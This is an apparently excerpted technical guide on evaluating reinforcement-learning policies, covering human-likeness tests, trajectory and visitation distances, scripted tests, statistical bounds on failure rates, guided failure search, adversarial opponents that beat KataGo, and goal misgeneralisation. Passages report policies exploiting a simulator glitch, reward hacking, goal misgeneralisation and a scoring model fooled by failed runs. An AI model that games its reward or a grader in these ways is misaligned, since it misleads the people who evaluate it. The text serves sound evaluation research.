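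*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people can tell a policy from a human player. Sixty participants watched pairs of videos in which a video-game character crossed a large map to reach a target, and said which video was more likely to show a human player. Both videos in a pair had the same target. Participants were right 84% of the time for one trained agent and 77% for another. Both agents reliably reached the target, so participants were not identifying them by their failures.

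The researchers also had to remove clues unrelated to navigation. Human players stood still for a moment at the end of their recordings because they stopped them by hand, so the researchers cut the last one to three seconds.

Participants also compared the two agents with each other. In the group that had seen the first agent next to human players, 78% of choices favoured that agent as more human-like, compared with 62% in the other group. The clips people have just watched may therefore affect what looks human to them, which is one reason to want a numerical measure.

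### Measuring the distance between two paths

A program could compare the two recordings step by step, but then a policy that paused once at the start would look wrong at every later step. *Dynamic time warping* avoids this by stretching parts of either recording to find the best match. If xᵢ is the policy's i-th state, yⱼ is the demonstration's j-th state and d is the distance between two states, the program fills in a table using

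D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The program starts from D(1, 1) = d(x₁, y₁), and the entry for the two final states is the distance between the recordings. Suppose the demonstration passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and the policy passes through 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, pausing at 0. The program matches both of the policy's zeros to the demonstration's single zero, so the distance is 0. This is a drawback if the pause matters, as it would for a robot that hesitates in a doorway.

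A raw distance is hard to interpret, because people also differ from each other. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, rescale it:

similarity = 1 − (agent − human) / (random − human)

Here "agent" is the agent's distance from the human recordings, "human" is the distance between human recordings, and "random" is the distance of a randomly acting agent from the human recordings. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the human recordings as they are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no closer than random behaviour, and a negative score means it is further away.

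### Comparing the states they visit

A tester can also ignore the order of events and compare how much time the policy and the demonstrator spend in each state. Let p(s) be the share of the policy's steps that end in state s, and q(s) the same share for the demonstrator. One measure of the difference, called the *total variation distance*, is

distance = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two never visit the same state.

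Suppose the garden's owner extends the flower bed one square north, so that two of the trampling robot's six steps now land on flowers and none of the gardener's do. If the tester records only whether each step lands on the bed or elsewhere, the distance is ½ × (|2/6 − 0| + |4/6 − 1|) = 1/3.

The result depends heavily on how the tester describes the states. Consider a third robot that goes three squares north and then three east, which also avoids the flowers. The table compares all three robots with the gardener, using the number of squares between two positions as d for the path distance:

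| Robot's route | Path distance | Visits, by exact square | Visits, bed or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, then north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, across the bed | 12 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| North, then east | 18 | 5/6 | 0 |

The harmless third robot scores worse on path distance than the trampling one. Comparing visits by exact square doesn't separate these two, because each shares only the final square with the gardener. Only the measure in the last column gives the answer the owner would want, and the tester had to know that flowers matter to choose that measure. But a tester who had never thought about flowers could still have learned from the exact-square comparison that two of the robots went somewhere unexpected.

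Other measures treat differences between states differently. The *Wasserstein distance*, which Guo and colleagues also use, takes into account how far the visits would have to move to match, so a robot that walks one square from the gardener's route scores better than one that walks across the garden. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prefer the chi-squared divergence:

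χ² = Σ p(s)² / q(s) − 1

This measure grows quickly when a policy spends time in states that the reference rarely visits. If the gardener stepped on the bed 1% of the time, the trampling robot's χ² would be about 10.6, while its total variation distance would be 0.32. If the gardener never stepped on the bed, χ² would be infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare visits instead of actions because a small difference in actions can greatly change which states are visited. A driver who takes one wrong turn and otherwise drives like the demonstrator differs in one action out of hundreds, but spends the rest of the journey on the wrong road. Their formula discounts later visits, so a tester who uses it on long episodes might miss a fault near the end.

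### Training a classifier to tell them apart

When there are too many states to count, a tester can train a classifier on recordings of both the policy and the demonstrator, then see how often it correctly labels new ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. For an ideal classifier that sees one state at a time, half of them from each source, the link to the total variation distance is exact:

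best accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

With the garden distance of 1/3, the best accuracy is 2/3. The classifier would label every step on the bed correctly and guess that all other steps came from the gardener.

Devlin and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on their navigation recordings and tested them on players who were not in the training data, with accuracy ranging from 58% to 85%. The best classifiers used only the character's position, while those that used the video probably learned details that didn't carry over to new recordings.

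The same classifiers were poor at predicting which of the two trained agents people would find more human-like. A classifier that can distinguish a policy from a person may therefore still be unable to identify whether a new version is closer to human behaviour. It can also rely on irrelevant differences, such as the pause at the end of the human recordings. Devlin and colleagues advise against using these classifiers as a reward, because a policy could learn to exploit a fixed classifier's mistakes.

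### Comparing inferred rewards

All of these measures can penalise the third garden robot for taking a different route, even though it seems to have the same goal as the gardener. A more demanding approach is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to both sets of recordings and compare the rewards it infers.

Two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour, for example if one is twice the other or includes a potential-based bonus. A method called EPIC, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, removes such differences first. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes out the adjusted reward as

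C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are randomly sampled states and actions. If someone adds a potential-based bonus to r, the bonus cancels out of C. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

distance = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

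However, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that researchers have mostly used EPIC to evaluate learned rewards. Using it to compare a policy with a demonstrator adds two sources of error. Many different rewards can explain the same recordings, so the two inferred rewards may differ even when the behaviour matches. The EPIC distance also depends on which states the tester samples, so it can't reveal a difference in how the two rewards treat flowers if none of the samples include the flower bed.

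### How often do people take an agent for a human?

In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) asked 22 evaluators to tell trained agents from people. The agents controlled a simulated hand in four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. People had recorded 25 demonstrations of each task by controlling the hand remotely.

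In each trial, an evaluator saw a human clip next to an agent's clip and chose the one they thought was human. The percentages below are the share of trials in which the evaluator chose the agent's clip. An agent that moved exactly like a person would score about 50%, because the evaluators would be guessing.

The study used the reinforcement learning algorithms RLPD, IQL and SAC. The proposed method, HiMAQ, makes each algorithm choose from short sequences of movements learned from the human recordings. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions without using a reward.

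| Agent | Taken for the human | Average task success |
|---|---|---|
| HiMAQ with RLPD | 43% | 61% |
| HiMAQ with IQL | 38% | 68% |
| HiMAQ with SAC | 34% | 32% |
| Plain RLPD | 25% | 68% |
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 11% |
| Plain SAC | 18% | 19% |
| Plain IQL | 13% | 14% |

The 43% is probably higher than it would be for typical runs, because the researchers ranked each agent's 25 runs by a mix of task success and human-likeness and showed clips only from the top five. Each of the 22 evaluators judged 24 pairs, which gives about 53 trials per agent if all ten agents in the study appeared equally often. The margin of error on 43% is then at least 13 percentage points. The lead over an earlier version of the method, which scored 37% with RLPD, could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 43% and plain SAC's 18%.

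How human a policy looks does not show whether it can do the task. Evaluators mistook plain RLPD and behavioural cloning for a human about equally often, although RLPD succeeded six times as often as behavioural cloning. On the hammer task, HiMAQ with SAC scored 0.64 for similarity to the human sequence of states but never succeeded. Plain RLPD succeeded every time but scored −0.03, meaning it was slightly less similar to the human recordings than random behaviour was.

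Success and looking human are still connected, because evaluators said they often recognised the SAC agents by their failures. But success isn't enough to look human. In Guo and colleagues' earlier study, which had 19 evaluators, plain SAC opened the door 43% of the time and was almost never taken for a human on that task.

Whether an unnatural movement matters depends on the robot's purpose. Plain RLPD opened the door in 96% of runs by pressing the handle with the back of its hand. That might be fine in a factory but unwelcome in a robot that works next to people. One evaluator described the hand as "glitching" through the handle. If that is accurate, the policy was exploiting a simulator error, which would be more serious than an unnatural movement.

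### Writing tests from the intended behaviour

A tester can also turn the intended behaviour into pass-or-fail tests, as programmers do with software. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* for a version of the game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. The trained policy controls one cook, and a person may control the other.

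They first listed situations that a good partner should be able to handle. They then turned each one into specific starting positions where the right response would be obvious to a person. Finally, they watched and played with trained agents to find situations they had missed. Their tests included:

| Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
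| The policy's cook is holding the wrong object | Put the object on the counter |
| The policy's cook is blocking its partner | Move out of the way |
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |

Small changes in position can alter what a learned policy does, so the researchers wrote several versions of each test and ran the policy 50 times. None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on tests with unusual kitchens and 95% on those with unusual partners, which suggests the tests were reasonable.

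Knott and colleagues also measured the average reward that each policy earned with 20 simulated partners. When they started training episodes from a wider range of positions, taken from games between people, the test scores rose, but the average reward stayed the same with one type of training partner and fell with another. Someone who looked only at reward would have seen no benefit or thought the change made the policy worse. In other comparisons, such as training with several partners copied from human play instead of one, both measures improved.

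More recent work on cooperative agents doesn't always use such tests. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained 60 agents on a simplified Overcooked and paired each one with all the others. This checks a policy against many partners but still measures its performance by return.

Scripted tests cover only what someone thought to include, and Knott and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a policy is robust. But the tests are easy to adapt to language-model agents. For example, a tester could give an agent a folder containing the only copy of a file, ask it to tidy up, and check whether the file is still there.

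### When the demonstration is a poor standard

Demonstrations cover few situations. The hand study had 25 demonstrations per task and used about nine-tenths of them for training, so its similarity scores were based on only two or three human recordings per task. If a policy behaves well in a situation no demonstrator faced, its behaviour may look like a deviation because there is no demonstration to compare it with.

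Demonstrators also make mistakes. In the ball-moving task, one evaluator judged a real human recording to be non-human because the hand overshot the target and its position had to be corrected twice. Controlling the hand remotely had made the movement awkward, so a policy that moved the ball smoothly could be less similar to the demonstration because it did the task better.

People also solve the same task in different ways, so averaging a policy's distances to their demonstrations can be misleading. Suppose one gardener goes east first and another goes north first. The third garden robot copies the second gardener exactly, so its path distances to the two gardeners are 18 and 0, an average of 9. The trampling robot's distances are 12 and 6, which also average 9. Using the distance to the nearest demonstration solves this problem, because the robots then score 0 and 6.

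A policy also deviates from the demonstration when it discovers a better strategy, as AlphaGo did with Move 37 in Go. One solution is to compare only outcomes, such as whether the policy and the demonstrator both open the door, regardless of how they do it. This suits language-model agents particularly well, because different series of commands can leave a computer in the same state. But the tester has to decide which outcomes to record. If the tester records only arrival times, the robot that tramples plants gets the same result as the gardener.

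The check also has to measure the outcome, not just whether the attempt looks right. In *CriticHack* (2026), a model that scored robot runs by their appearance gave a higher average score to runs that failed because the robot acted on the wrong object (0.701) than to successful runs (0.651).

Another reply is to use the demonstration only to find constraints, such as staying off the flowers, and let the policy do anything else. Devlin and colleagues describe a 2009 study of robots passing people in a hallway, which counted how often a robot broke rules such as the one requiring it to move to the right. Constraints allow new strategies, but experts have to write the constraints. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a designer who left something out of the reward can leave it out of the constraints too.

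Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy as a starting point that trained policies can improve on. They argue that designers choose a proxy reward with some familiar pattern of behaviour in mind, so the proxy can become a poor guide when a policy behaves differently, as when the cars in Pan and colleagues' simulation stopped on the ramp. They therefore trained policies on the proxy reward minus a penalty for visiting different states from the reference policy. This penalty raised the true reward in all four of the realistic settings they tested.

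A tester can apply the same reasoning to a finished policy. When the policy's behaviour is far from the demonstration, a high return is weaker evidence of good behaviour, though the distance alone doesn't show that the policy is wrong. The tester should therefore start by watching the rollouts that differ most from the demonstration.

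## How many rollouts are enough, and how are rare failures found?

A policy that fails in 2% of runs has a 55% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure, so a tester who sees nothing wrong in 30 runs can't conclude that the policy never fails. The rarer the failure a tester has to rule out, the more runs they need.

### What a clean record shows

If a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

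p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A policy that failed more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n rollouts without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
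| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By the same reasoning, a tester needs about 2,995 runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens on average once in a thousand runs.

Robot researchers rarely get near these numbers. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) say in *AnyRank* that papers usually summarise a policy's performance from 20 to 30 runs on a physical robot. Even if every run succeeds, the policy could still have a failure rate of about 10% to 14%.

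Whether a bound is low enough depends on how people will use the policy. A failure rate of 1% might be fine for a game-playing program, but a robot that does its task 100 times a day would fail about once a day. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that considers one at-fault car accident bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of good driving, and point out that it would have to test the car for at least that distance. By the formula above, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million miles.

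### When the arithmetic fails

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the policy will meet in use, and that the viewer recognises every failure.

Runs can easily fail to be independent. If neither the garden robot nor the garden behaves randomly, 300 runs from the same square are one run repeated 300 times. A milder version of this problem appears in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), where a robot folded a towel from five starting arrangements, ten times each. Fifty independent clean runs would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. But if the starting arrangement entirely determined the result, the 50 runs would count as only five, and the bound for starting arrangements in general would be 45%.

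Test conditions can matter just as much. The same researchers tested one policy on cleaning up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of runs with a towel and mug like those in its training data, but in only 28% with a checkered towel and a taller mug. Even a perfect record with the first set would have been weak evidence of how the policy would perform with the second.

The upper bound on the failure rate is too low if viewers miss failures. If they notice only half of them, 300 runs that look clean give a bound of about 2%, not 1%.

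Testers can also undermine the calculation by testing revised policies until one passes. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a team revises its policy after each failed test but the failure rate stays at 1%, there is about a 63% chance that one of the first 20 versions will pass. The team should therefore report how many versions it tested, and run a fresh test on the passing version before relying on it.

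### Episodes and seeds

Extra rollouts of one policy give a better estimate of how that policy behaves, but not of how a policy trained by the same method with a different random seed would behave.

Henderson and colleagues trained ten policies with TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They then split the policies into two groups of five and averaged each group's returns. The two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a significance test on the difference gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will produce very different averages by chance. The experiment therefore shows that averages over five seeds can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

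A formula shows why more episodes can't make up for too few seeds. Let B be the spread in average return between policies from different seeds, and W the spread between episodes of the same policy, both measured as standard deviations. With S seeds and E episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall average is

√(B² / S + W² / (S × E))

Suppose B is 100 and W is 50:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
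|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 45 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 45 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 22 |

Running ten times as many episodes barely changes the error. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 training seeds halves it, but each extra seed requires another full training run.

The formula for clean records also works for seeds. If all five seeds tested produce a policy that does the task properly, up to 45% of seeds could still produce one that doesn't. This matters to anyone recommending the training method, but someone who only wants to use one of the five policies needs to test only that policy, many times.

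Versions saved at different points in one training run are different policies too. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid at 50 points in its training, measuring how often it fell over, and found that later versions were not always more reliable. Finding no failures in one version therefore doesn't show that the next is reliable.

### What a hand-picked video can support

A single video proves that the policy did something at least once, which can be enough to refute a general claim. For instance, the video of the flailing swimmer proved that a policy could earn a respectable return on Swimmer without swimming.

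A hand-picked video of success is much weaker evidence. If a policy succeeds in only 10% of its runs, a researcher who records 30 runs has a 96% chance of getting at least one success, so almost any policy that sometimes works can produce a good video. A run chosen because it was clean gives no upper bound on the failure rate. Even a single clean run chosen at random gives an upper bound of only 95%, which is nearly useless.

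Choosing among seeds causes the same problem. If one seed in ten produces a policy that walks properly, a researcher who trains ten policies has a 65% chance of getting at least one to film. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only the best few of several training runs, and a video of the best policy from the best seed involves both kinds of selection. A caption can fix much of this by giving the number of seeds and runs, the number that succeeded, and the rule for choosing the clip.

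### Steering tests towards risky situations

A tester can find rare failures much faster by looking where they are likely. Uesato and colleagues did this for two policies in simulation. One drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell over.

Their method trains a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation. The finished policies fail too rarely to provide enough examples. The humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 episodes would contain only about three falls. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the policies failed more often:

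1. During training, record each episode's starting situation, how far training has progressed, and whether the policy failed.
2. Train the predictor on these records.
3. Draw 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and run the finished policy only on the one that the predictor rates as riskiest.
4. Repeat with a new draw until the policy fails.

They tried this on five trained agents for each task. The table gives the median results for finding one failure:

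| Task | Episodes, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Time, random testing | Time, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, so the saving in time was smaller than the saving in episodes. But random testing could easily have missed the humanoid's falls. It would have needed about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one, more than the researchers used to train the policy.

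They also tried rerunning the starting situations that had caused failures in training. For the median humanoid, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one humanoid it found none, because the policy had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others. The predictor works better because it can identify risky poses that the policy has never started from. It still depends on the finished policy failing in ways similar to its earlier versions, so it could miss a fault that appeared only late in training.

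### Why a failure found by search is not a failure rate

The guided search found one fall in 33 episodes, but it deliberately picked dangerous poses, which are rare in ordinary use. Dividing falls by episodes gives about 3%, which overestimates the humanoid's failure rate by a factor of more than 3,000.

A tester can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives less weight to situations that come up more often in the search than in ordinary use. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure in situation x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

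Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend, and the car crashes on 10% of those but never on the others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them on tracks with a sharp bend, and sees about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the 50 crashes count as one, giving the correct estimate of 1 in 1,000. Testing on randomly chosen tracks would produce about one crash in 1,000 episodes, and an estimate based on one crash could easily be several times too high or too low.

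This correction works only if the tester knows p(x) and has some chance of testing every situation in which the policy can fail. If the car also crashes on a few straight tracks, each of those crashes has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, or 99 times the weight of a crash on a bend. A test that misses them all can therefore give far too low an estimate.

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. Guided testing needed 750 episodes for the driving policy, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. Even with guided testing, estimating the humanoid's failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall.

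The estimates also helped in choosing between policies. In random testing, 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid never fell, so there was no reason to prefer one of the 36 over another. Guided testing identified a version that was more than three times as reliable as the choice from random testing.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In a two-player game, the opponent largely determines which situations arise. A tester can therefore freeze a policy and train a second one only to beat it.

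*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this with KataGo, a program that plays Go better than the best humans. The trained opponent won by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. It could win even when KataGo used up to 10 million steps of look-ahead search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs with it without a computer's help.

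Finding this weakness through ordinary games would have taken a very long time, because good players have little reason to create such positions. A recording of KataGo beating a professional could be representative of its games against professionals and still not show the weakness.

KataGo's developer then added positions from these attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked by training new opponents against the updated versions. One opponent won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 search steps per move. The developer added positions from that opponent too, but another opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps per move. These win rates were lower than the original attack's, so the extra training probably made the weakness harder to exploit, but it didn't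 remove it. After fixing a failure, a team should therefore search again, because a policy can handle the recorded examples and still fail on similar ones.

The 56% win rate comes from games between KataGo and one specially trained opponent, so it is almost no help in estimating how often KataGo loses to ordinary players. A tester needs the failure rate in ordinary use if nobody is trying to make the policy fail. But if someone can benefit from making it fail, a failure that is rare in ordinary use can become common, because an attacker can cause it on purpose.

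### Judging imagined behaviour before deployment

Running a policy to find its failures can be unacceptable if a failure would break a robot or hurt someone. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed showing people imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, is for policies that learn their reward from human judgements. It trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses this model to create trajectories for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral.

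ReQueST creates four kinds of trajectory, each meant to expose a different problem with the learned reward:

| Trajectory | What the person's labels can reveal |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the learned reward favours |
| Lowest predicted reward | Whether the learned reward has the right idea of danger |
| Most disagreement among several copies of the learned reward | Cases that the existing labels don't settle |
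| Least like earlier trajectories | Situations that nobody has labelled yet |

Inspecting the trajectories with the highest predicted reward is a direct check for reward hacking. If the garden robot had learned its reward this way, these trajectories might include a short cut across the flowers, which the owner could label as bad before the robot went near the flower bed. This would work only if the model of the garden included the flower bed.

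The researchers tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. In training, the agent started near the goal and so rarely came across the trap, but in the test it started near the trap. With ReQueST, the learned reward identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which asked for labels only on states the agent had visited, produced agents that failed 75% of the time.

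These results are promising, but the experiments replaced human labellers with programs that always gave the correct label. A person might misjudge a strange imagined trajectory, and the researchers note that trajectories can become incomprehensible if the method doesn't keep them realistic. The agent may also enter unsafe states while it collects data for the model of the environment.

As with the other searches, the share of bad trajectories ReQueST produces isn't a failure rate. ReQueST chooses trajectories because they are informative, and some of them could never happen. The trajectories also test the learned reward, not the finished policy, so someone still has to watch the policy run.

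### Comparing two policies with few runs

A tester often needs to know only which of two policies is better, which can sometimes take far fewer runs than measuring a low failure rate. The usual statistical tests require the tester to fix the number of runs in advance. If the tester checks the result after every run and stops as soon as it looks significant, each check is another chance for a random difference to pass the test, and false conclusions become more common than the test's stated error rate.

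*Sequential tests* allow this checking. In STEP, a test that Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, the tester chooses a maximum number of runs and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 5%. Before the first run, a program works out which combinations of successes and failures would justify stopping at each point while keeping the total risk within that limit.

The researchers applied STEP to the towel-folding robot, comparing a policy from early in training with a later version. Over 50 runs each, the early policy succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. With STEP, the comparison could have ended after 19 to 23 runs of each policy, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. Two other policies, which put a carrot on a plate, had success rates of 68% and 76%, and 100 runs of each were not enough for STEP to reach a decision. The researchers calculated that a gap of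 this size would require a maximum of about 500 runs per policy. An improvement of eight percentage points reported from 30 runs therefore probably can't be distinguished from luck.

STEP accepts only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit or a return, provided the tester can put it on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with an evidence score X of 1 and updates it after each pair of runs:

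new X = X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result affects X. The new policy counts as better if X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk, so the threshold is 20 for a 5% risk. If the new policy always scored 0.4 more than the old one and ξ were 0.5, X would grow by 20% with each pair and reach 20 after 17 pairs.

The threshold works because X doesn't grow on average if the new policy is no better. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long they play. The tester can therefore check X after every pair of runs and still have at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better.

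In a comparison of robot policies on five simulated tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598 runs, 70% fewer than the 2,000 in a fixed plan. On five tasks with physical robots, it needed 286 runs instead of 500. It also distinguished a trained PPO policy from a trained DDPG policy on HalfCheetah after eight runs of each, but a claim about the two algorithms would need policies trained from many seeds.

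To find out which policy behaves better, a tester could run these tests on a score other than the reward, such as whether the robot stayed off the flowers in each run or how a rater judged the recording.

Ranking many policies is harder because the number of pairs grows quickly. Seven policies make 21 pairs. To keep the overall risk of a mistake at 10%, the simplest method divides that risk among the pairs, leaving about 0.5% for each, which requires many more runs. Badithela and colleagues' method, AnyRank, starts with a similar division, but when it settles one pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the risk to the pairs still undecided. It also uses the results so far to choose which policy to run next.

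AnyRank needed about half as many runs as the simplest method on records from four robot policies. The saving was much smaller in one simulated test with 20 policies, where AnyRank used 9,075 runs and the simplest method used 9,220, although AnyRank settled slightly more pairs.

AnyRank also leaves policies tied when the evidence doesn't show which is better. Badithela and colleagues compared it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns people's preferences between pairs of policies into a complete ranking. With 2,450 runs of seven policies, the model ranked one policy second and another third, but with 5,106 runs it swapped them. With the larger number of runs, AnyRank ranked the two weakest policies sixth and seventh but left the top five tied.

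## What can watching a policy not reveal?

Recording more runs helps a tester find rare failures. But a recording shows only the situations that came up, from wherever the camera was, and a person still has to interpret it. Each of these limits can lead to mistakes that more recordings of the same kind won't correct.

### Which goal did the policy learn?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The policy earned 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. After training, it competently ran to the end of the level and got the coin. Someone who watched a thousand runs would probably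 say that it had learned to fetch coins.

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the policy still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. Unlike reward hacking, it leads to a poor return in the new situation. But on the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same actions and the same return, so neither recordings nor scores from those levels could have shown which goal the policy had learned.

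Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their policy collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The policy's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A recording was more informative than the percentage, since it showed the character jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

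Watching therefore works well once someone has moved the coin. The hard part is knowing what to move. Even after the coin experiment, the policy might have been going right, or it might have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated these explanations by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through:

| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is to go right | If the goal is the end wall | What the policy did |
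|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| End wall that lets the character through | Goes to the coin | Passes through the wall | Stops at the wall | Passed through all 114 times it reached the wall |

The training method also produced a second network, which estimates how valuable each state is. Its estimates were highest for states just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But the policy ran straight past those states. A tester who used these estimates to explain the policy's behaviour would have named the wrong goal.

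Sometimes there is no agreed standard for judging what a policy does. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The policy went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This is a failure only if the designer wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes did not distinguish between these goals.

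The remedy is to vary the environment so that the possible goals call for different actions. During training, this can take surprisingly little variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the policy became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a policy trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find cheese in a maze, they placed the cheese within larger and larger regions of the top right corner, and the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

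Armstrong and colleagues propose asking a person which goal is right. Their program, ACE, used 50 levels with moved coins, and no rewards from those levels, to produce two candidate goals. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each. After further training on the chosen goal, the policy collected 71.70% of the coins. The developers reported this figure themselves, and others can't easily check the method because ACE is proprietary.

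### How much does behaviour reveal about a reward?

As in the coin experiment, more than one reward can often explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity, such as whether one reward is twice the other or gives 5 more in every state, from ambiguity that matters. The ambiguity matters when two rewards favour the same behaviour in the environment the tester watched but different behaviour elsewhere.

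Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated the size of the ambiguity for one type of policy. They assume that the policy maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. Now take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. The reward

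f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π the best policy, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that could come next. Since the choice of v is free, infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour perfectly.

The garden robot's grid has 16 squares, with four possible moves in each, so a full description of the reward contains 64 numbers. Unlimited watching would reveal the probability of every move, but the four probabilities in a square must add up to 1, so each square supplies only three independent numbers, or 48 in total. The other 16 are the free choices of v, one for each square. More recordings would make the 48 estimates more accurate without narrowing down the 16. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit unlimited data equally well,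 whether the data are expert demonstrations or people's comparisons of rollouts.

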